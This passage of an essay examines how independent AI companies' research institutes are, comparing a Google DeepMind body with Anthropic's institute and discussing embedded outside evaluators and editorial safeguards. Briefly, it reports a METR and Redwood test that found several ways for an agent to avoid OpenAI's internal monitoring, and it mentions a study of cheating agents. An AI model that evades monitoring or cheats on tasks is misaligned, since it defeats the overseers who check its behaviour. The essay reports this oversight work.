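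The Abdallas measured how common the money was but not how it affected researchers' conclusions. Medicine has better evidence on that effect. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Standard measures of bias did not fully explain the difference, which suggests that a sponsor can influence results through choices that look acceptable individually, such as what to compare a drug with.

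Essays on AGI are much harder to compare than drug trials, so nobody can apply the figure directly to the institute. But the medical finding weakens the common defence that honest researchers will reach the same conclusions whoever pays them, because most of the researchers in those drug studies were presumably honest too.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic set up a similar body earlier in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put its staff at about 30. It combines three of Anthropic's research teams: the Societal Impacts team, the economic research team and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do. Jack Clark, the co-founder whose newsletter covered the study of cheating agents, leads it as Anthropic's head of public benefit.

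| | DeepMind Institute | Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Three Google and Alphabet executives | An Anthropic co-founder |
| Staff | No known full-time staff | About 30 people |
| Main output | Essays | Research on jobs, misuse, the values AI systems express and human control over them |
| Help for outsiders who want to check it | References in some essays | A dataset for outside researchers |
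| Outside board or editor | None known | None known |

Anthropic's arrangement is no more independent at the top, since Clark is a co-founder and executive of the company. Its early hires include people with reputations of their own, such as the economist Anton Korinek and Matt Botvinick, who used to work at Google DeepMind. They could leave and say why, which gives them some influence, but Anthropic can decide what they work on.

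The main advantage of in-house research is the material it produces. The page for Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* team lists a study of what nearly 81,000 users want from AI and a dataset meant to help independent researchers study how people use Claude. An economist who doubts Anthropic's account of its users can analyse the data and publish a different account. But Anthropic chooses which data to release, so a sceptic would want to know what it left out. The company also says it uses the team's findings to improve its products, which gives it a commercial interest in the research.

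The institute's essays are harder to check in this way. A reader can dispute Cave's argument about utopia without any data from Google, but cannot test a claim that rests on what an author saw inside the company. Google DeepMind could publish the data behind such claims alongside the essays, starting with the logs of the agent swarm if it has not already released them.

### Outside inspection

An inspector can ask for things a company would rather not show, while an insider's essay contains what its author wants to tell the public and is free to reveal. Two of Google's competitors agreed to something like this kind of inspection in the autumn of 2026.

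Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, much the same access as its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

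OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed in advance and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run of its most capable models. Without access to OpenAI, an outside writer could have argued that companies should monitor training, but would not have known that OpenAI was not doing so.

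The comparison with bank examiners is generous to the AI companies. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away for writing a harsh report. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Cotra's doubts about auditing also apply here, because an inspector with access still needs to know what counts as a pass.

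Google DeepMind does not seem to have announced an equivalent. Its outside testers examined Gemini 4 Argon for dangerous abilities, and in December 2025 it expanded its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, promising to share models, data and ideas for joint research. That is more than many AI companies offer. But testing and joint research are different from having outsiders in the building who can inspect training runs, incident records and the review councils' decisions. Google may have private arrangements that go further.

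A good way for the institute to show its independence would be to publish an essay arguing that Google should admit embedded evaluators on the terms Anthropic has accepted. The burden would fall on Google, and it could not object that this would put it behind its main rivals, since two of them have already taken this step.

### Safeguards that outsiders could check

The easiest improvement would be to publish editorial rules. These could state who chooses the essays, whether Google's lawyers or communications staff see drafts, and whether they can demand changes. If each essay ended with a sentence like Carlsmith's, readers would know who had reviewed it. The rules could also let employees publish rejected essays elsewhere, which would make a rejection matter much less.

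An outside editor would do more, if Google could not easily dismiss them. In 1999, during President Clinton's impeachment, the American Medical Association fired the editor of its journal, JAMA, for publishing a survey of students' opinions on what counts as sex. After an outcry, the association created an oversight committee to evaluate the editor and to stand between the editor and the association's managers. The institute could start smaller by giving an outsider the final decision on essays about Google's conduct, where Legg, Hassabis and Manyika have the clearest conflict of interest.

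Google could also disclose the institute's budget and any fees it pays to outside authors. Disclosure would not stop Google from cutting the budget after an unwelcome essay, but committing the money in advance would make that harder. In 2019 Facebook put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, and a website of essays would need far less.

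None of these measures would reveal essays that employees never propose. It would help a little if the institute reported each year how many proposals it received from inside and outside Google, how many it rejected, and how many authors withdrew after a company review. If it also listed the subjects of the rejected essays, with the authors' permission, outsiders could see whether criticism of Google was missing because nobody had proposed any or because the editors had rejected it.
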